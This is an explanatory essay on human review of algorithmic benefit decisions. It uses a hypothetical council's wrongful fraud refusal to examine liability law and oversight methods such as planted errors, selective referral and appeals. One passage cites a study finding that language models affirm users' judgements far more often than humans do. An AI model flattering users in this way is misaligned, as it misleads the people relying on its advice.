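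A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under some conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Even if it had become law, it would have done little for our claimant, because its preamble excluded cases in which a system only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The harm in those cases could be traced to that person. This was an especially clear example of Wagner's binary pattern, since an officer's click would have removed the case from the directive.

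An American court has been more willing to look beyond the final decision-maker. Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer and did not make hiring decisions.

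In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley's case against Workday to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Mobley's complaint, employers had handed part of their traditional task of screening applicants to Workday's software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which takes no such part in hiring. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go ahead provisionally on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling found that Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

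Under Mobley's theory, as under the SCHUFA ruling, a company that influences many decisions may have to answer for them even though its customers make the final choice. But Mobley's theory depends on laws against discrimination. It would not help a woman whom the software confused with another woman of the same name unless such mistakes were more common in, say, one ethnic group.

### Organisations, employees and contracts

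The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has set out how existing English law would deal with accidental harm from AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the statement, published in July, is guidance that does not bind the courts. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*, the statement proposes no new principles. Liability will depend heavily on the facts, including whether the user was a business and how far anyone verified the output. An organisation that acts on a result without checking it therefore takes a risk, although nobody can say in advance how much checking will be enough.

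The ICO considers that an organisation remains responsible for data protection even when it has an AI agent do the work. If the council replaced its officer with an agent that refused claims by itself, the council would still be responsible for the refusals.

Employees seldom pay damages for such mistakes. An employer in England is normally liable for harm that its staff cause through negligence at work, and it has more money, so people generally sue the employer. In theory the employer can then recover its loss from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this in 1957, in a case about a lorry driver who had injured his father, but insurers later agreed not to make such claims in ordinary cases. A council officer is much more likely to be disciplined than to pay damages.

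The contract between the supplier and the organisation mostly determines how they split the loss. The supplier may limit its liability to a year's fees, exclude certain losses or require the organisation to check every output. It may also promise to indemnify the organisation, which means covering what the organisation has to pay others. English courts can refuse to enforce some exclusions in a supplier's standard terms if they are unreasonable. These clauses don't take away the claimant's rights against the council, because she never agreed to them.

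The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wants duties at every stage of the supply chain, with those best able to prevent harm responsible for doing so. That principle would not always favour the customer. Although the supplier was best placed to know about mistaken matches at other councils, only this council could know how little time its officer had.

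### One wrongful refusal

The claimant with the common name wants her benefit first, and the simplest way to get it is to appeal. The letter with her National Insurance number should be enough evidence, and she does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the decision was automated. If she can also show that the refusal had no meaningful human involvement, she can require the council to have a person look at it.

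Compensation for the weeks without money is harder to get. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, decided in the late 1980s, an official refused a man unemployment benefit, and the man won on appeal and then sued for negligence. The Court of Appeal held that the official owed him no duty of care in deciding the claim, because Parliament had provided the appeal as the remedy. The council would rely on that case, so the officer's failure to open the letter might not matter in a negligence claim.

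She has a better chance under data protection law. A person can claim compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the UK GDPR. The council is the "controller" because it decided why and how to use her data. She could argue that it breached its duty to keep personal data accurate when it treated her as having somebody else's job. If the decision was solely automated and the council never told her so or gave her a way to contest it, that would be a second breach. She would still have to prove the damage, and courts may award little for a few weeks of worry.

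The supplier is in a stronger position. If it only sold software that the council runs on its own computers, it may never have handled her data. If it did handle the data for the council, it is a "processor", and is liable to her only if it broke a duty that applies to processors or went against the council's lawful instructions. Its silence about the mistakes at two other councils might not count as either. She may therefore have no legal claim against the supplier, even though it had the weakest moral excuse of anyone involved.

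The council might have one, depending on the contract. Suppose the matching rule has led to 60 wrongful refusals. The council pays each person £500 in compensation and spends £300 on reopening each case:

60 × (£500 + £300) = £48,000

The council cannot count the benefits themselves as a loss, since it owed them anyway. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to the annual fee of £30,000, the council will bear at least £18,000 of the £48,000 loss. It could bear the whole loss if the contract made it responsible for checking every match, or if the supplier showed that the rule chosen by the council's own programmer was the cause. The council would have a much better case if the contract had required the supplier to pass on other customers' reports of mistaken matches.

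## What makes human review effective in an organisation?

The council could avoid another 60 wrongful refusals if its officers noticed mistaken matches in time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the council.

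| Condition | Meaning | What the council could check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Whether an officer can pay a flagged claim without a second signature |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including what they could do about it | Minutes per claim, compared with how long the file takes to read; whether officers can explain how the software matches people |
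| Self-control | The person can decide on any available action and carry it out | Whether officers miss more errors late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do the job properly | Whether targets or appraisals reward refusals |

A reviewer can meet some of these conditions but not others. The officer who refused the claimant with the common name had causal power but did not know how the software matched people. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person has causal power, knowledge and self-control, but the wrong intentions.

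The first three conditions are also the ones that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility. So if the council excuses its officer because four minutes was too short to find out the truth, it cannot also present the officer's review as an effective safeguard.

An organisation can easily undermine its reviewers' good intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview but also correct unfairness in the software's ranking, which may mean inviting people who look less suitable. They also warn that compulsory reports on overrides, like the justifications the Polish counsellors had to type, may deter reviewers from justified overrides. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records the British regulator's advice that reviewers need to be confident that they won't be penalised for overriding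 the system. The council could test this by checking what happened to officers who gave good reasons for an override that later proved wrong. Faas and colleagues suggest that satisfying work may also encourage good intentions, though it cannot prevent bad ones.

The four conditions are hard to dispute, partly because someone who is able to prevent a harm, knows how to do it and wants to do it will usually prevent it. They are more useful for explaining why a review fails than for predicting whether it will work. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough.

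### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that adding a reviewer makes a questionable system safe. The paper, which Crick cites, reviews 41 policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised people's discretion to depart from the output, and seven called for meaningful human input.

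Green's first objection is that most research has found that people cannot do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. The second objection is that the policies nevertheless make faulty systems look acceptable, and let the people who chose those systems blame the end-users.

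Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible. Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would not justify a system with an unjust purpose, and might make it harder to oppose.

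Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. In a robot's control loop, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back. Most decisions about people have no such return path, so readers learn little from the phrase about what the person sees or can change. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, list some of the details an organisation would have to supply, including the reviewer's options, data, time and liability. Wilson and colleagues would also ask what effect the person has on the decisions, and what evidence there is for it. They do not measure how many organisations could not answer.

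Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. It would test the arrangement on lay people in a laboratory, then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it after launch. Second, the agency would have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

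Our council could give its officers 200 old claims with known answers, half of them with the software's flags, and show councillors the results before buying anything. The officers might do better in the test than at work, because they would know someone was watching and would have no queue. Councillors' approval is also a weak safeguard if they have little interest in the subject, and Nouws found that Dutch politicians paid little attention to such systems until there was a scandal.

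### Is a flawed reviewer better than none?

Defenders of human review can cite the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who recognised many faulty scores. Review can help even when it misses most of the software's mistakes. Suppose 30 of the council's 100 flagged claims are honest, and the officer recognises only ten of them but never clears a fraudulent one. Ten honest claimants then keep their benefit, although the officer misses the other 20.

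Other defenders of human review care about accountability as well as accuracy. Ali Shah, who helps businesses use AI responsibly, said in an Oxford Internet Institute (2026) discussion that having somebody accountable who has helped make a decision is central to "the social covenant we have with each other".

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare the reviewer with different alternatives. If the council is going to use the software anyway, the ten people are better off with the officer. But if it would never have bought the software without an officer to check it, the officer's presence also helped bring about the other 20 wrongful refusals. Green does not want governments to remove reviewers and let algorithms run alone. Both sides could therefore agree to keep the officer for now while disagreeing about whether having one is a good reason to adopt the system. Neither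 side can assume that a reviewer helps, since most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made outcomes worse.

### Planting known errors

The regulator's "mystery shopping" idea can show how many mistakes a reviewer catches. But if the council plants only honest claims that have been wrongly flagged, an officer who clears every claim would get a perfect score, so it also has to plant claims that deserve refusal. Suppose it plants 20 of each, and the officer clears 12 of the honest claims and two of the fraudulent ones.

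The officer has recognised 60% of the honest claims, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. If the council planted 240 honest claims over a year and the officer cleared 144, the range would narrow to about 54–66%. Reviewing forty planted claims at four minutes each takes 160 minutes, so the council would do better to plant a few each week.

Deliberately planting errors can also help reviewers stay alert. Sterz and colleagues mention "learned carelessness", which develops when a system causes no trouble for a long time. They cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training get better at identifying them later.

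But the council can only plant errors that somebody has thought of. If nobody there realises that two claimants can share a name and date of birth, the test will not include such a case, and an officer could score well while still refusing people like our claimant. Officers may also warn one another about the test if managers use the results to punish them.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

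Reviewers would have more time for each case if they received only those that are difficult for the software. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In some tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the set.

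Letting reviewers pick out the difficult cases themselves may work less well. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI system's advice less when it would help them most. Himmelreich recommends that people who know they have this weakness commit in advance to deferring to the system.

The council's officer has 400 minutes to review 100 flagged claims. Suppose the software gives 40 of them a fraud probability of at least 0.8, and four of those are honest. The other 60 are between 0.5 and 0.8, and 26 are honest. Suppose also that the officer never clears a fraudulent claim, and recognises a third of honest claims when she spends four minutes on each, half when she spends just under seven, and three-quarters when she spends ten.

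| Arrangement | Time per reviewed claim | Honest claimants refused | Frauds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer reviews all 100 | 4 min | 20 | 0 |
| Software refuses the top 40, officer reviews the other 60 | 6 min 40 s | 4 + 13 = 17 | 0 |
| Software pays the lower 60, officer reviews the top 40 | 10 min | 1 | 34 |
| Council adds staff and reviews all 100 | 10 min | 7.5 on average | 0 |

Automatically refusing the 40 most suspicious claims wrongly refuses only three fewer honest people than the present arrangement does. Automatically paying the 60 least suspicious wrongly refuses 19 fewer, but also pays 34 fraudulent claims. If the council considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment, automatic refusal does harm equivalent to 68 wrongful payments (17 × 4) and automatic payment 38 (1 × 4 + 34). If it considers the two mistakes equally bad, the figures are 17 and 35,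 so automatic refusal does less harm.

More staff would give the best result on either weighting. Reviewing all 100 claims properly would take 1,000 minutes, ten hours more than the council spends now, and would prevent 12 or 13 wrongful refusals. The recognition rates are invented, but the council could estimate its own by planting errors and varying the time allowed for each review.

Selective referral works badly when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result. The claimant's name and date of birth matched the employment record exactly, so her claim might well have been among the top 40. The decisions that the software makes without referral would also still count as automated in law.

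### Second reviews and appeals

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. If two officers each independently miss two-thirds of the honest claims, both will miss about 44% of them. But officers who read the same file may miss the same things, especially if the second can see what the first decided. Each may also rely on the other to be careful. The council should therefore ask the second officer to decide before seeing the first decision, and make one named person responsible for the result.

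Appeals can bring in information that nobody at the council has, such as the claimant's knowledge that she has no job. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decisions, says the reviewer of a challenged decision should see the original data and any new evidence, and should be able to change the result. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests.

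Green objects that relying on appeals puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. A month is also a long time to wait for rent money. Appeals therefore work best as an addition to careful first decisions.

Appeals can also reveal faults in the system. The ICO notes that if reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the software may have a problem. The council's fraud manager ignored this warning. But if four out of five appeals succeed, that does not mean 80% of all refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The council should re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged, and tell the officers how their decisions turned out.

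An organisation should be careful about feeding reviewers' decisions back into the software. The ICO warns that reviewers can introduce new errors into the system. It also wants organisations to be able to reopen decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable, and suggests preparing an alternative process in case a review casts doubt on the whole system.

### How records change the work

Records help an organisation find out who changed what. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, describes an Austrian case in which record-keeping and other controls persuaded a court that decisions were not solely automated. The controls also included training advisers to make independent assessments and discussing the results with the people concerned.

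But keeping records also changes what people do. In 1993, Philip Agre observed that computers can track work only after somebody has divided it into units that a computer can record, and that workers then adapt to the tracking. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) draws on Agre to argue that records kept for accountability have the same effect. Its survey of 100 practitioners found that record-keeping was widespread, that internal and external requirements sometimes conflicted, and that some employees resisted the practices.

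If the council requires officers to choose a reason from a list, for example, they may favour evidence that fits the list. Detailed logs also let managers watch their staff closely, and they add to the personal data the council holds about claimants.

Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records from a system, such as a log of each click, from records about it, such as who designed it and how they tested it. The council needs both. If it records everything the officer does but not who chose the matching rule or the four-minute limit, an investigator will find far more evidence against the officer than against anyone else.

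### The people around the reviewer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many cases and changes the software or the way people work with it. The matching rule needed this second layer, because an officer could not have repaired it by correcting one claim. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

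At the council, the officer would correct one mistaken match, an analyst would notice that such matches were common and have the rule changed, and a compliance officer could insist on the change. This works only if they share information. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers can get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also ask whether overseers can intervene and whether intervening is practical.

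Researchers turned the framework into a template for documenting who does what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case revealed that responsibility might become diffused between two official overseers, which is useful to know before launch. However, the researchers were testing their own template, and they did not test whether filling it in reduced harm.

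In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) thinks relationships between people matter more than a framework of roles suggests. On this view, officers develop expertise by working with other people, so good oversight depends on how professionals get on with their colleagues, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. Banks worries that a confident score or a fluent answer will discourage professionals from asking a colleague, and cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, on average.

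All three relationships could have helped our claimant. A colleague might have seen a mistaken match before, the programmer could have explained the matching rule, and a phone call to the claimant would probably have settled the question. The council can check whether such conversations happen, for example by asking officers when they last spoke to a programmer. Banks offers a theory but doesn't test it. Close colleagues can also share prejudices.

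### When full automation may be better

Green would let an algorithm decide alone, or nearly alone, if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy in rigorous, transparent tests. In such cases, too much human involvement could make decisions worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion, Green would by default have a person make it, even if the algorithm is good.

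The ICO found that some recruiting managers merely approved the rejection of low-scoring candidates. It says employers must either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or treat the decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37% said they already automated rejections entirely.

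If the council's officer clears none of the 30 honest claims, claimants lose nothing when the council drops the review. The council could use the 400 minutes to hear 20 appeals of 20 minutes each, or to test the matching rule. It would also have to admit that software had made the decision.

But even a poor review can be worth keeping. If the officer recognises ten of the 30 honest claims, and one of the other 20 claimants appeals and wins, 19 people are left without their money. Automatic refusal would leave fewer people unpaid only if at least 12 of the 30 appealed and won, and those 12 would still have to wait. If only about 5% of people appeal, as Cigna estimated for its patients, full automation would be much worse.

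Shoosmiths point out that Britain's recent reform weakens the incentive to involve a person before a decision, because the law now allows full automation in many more cases. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports that 91% of British adults have concerns about important decisions made without human input. These concerns are a good reason not to present an automated refusal as a human one, though they do not prove that a four-minute review protects anyone.

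Himmelreich's argument for deferring to AI would apply to refusals as well as payments, while Shah's would favour a person for both. The consequences for claimants are a reason to treat payments and refusals differently. Most of the council's 900 unflagged claimants gain from quick payment, and the council can correct an underpayment later if claimants have an easy way to report it. A wrongly refused claimant may lose her home before the council corrects its mistake, so the council should spend its officers' time on refusals.
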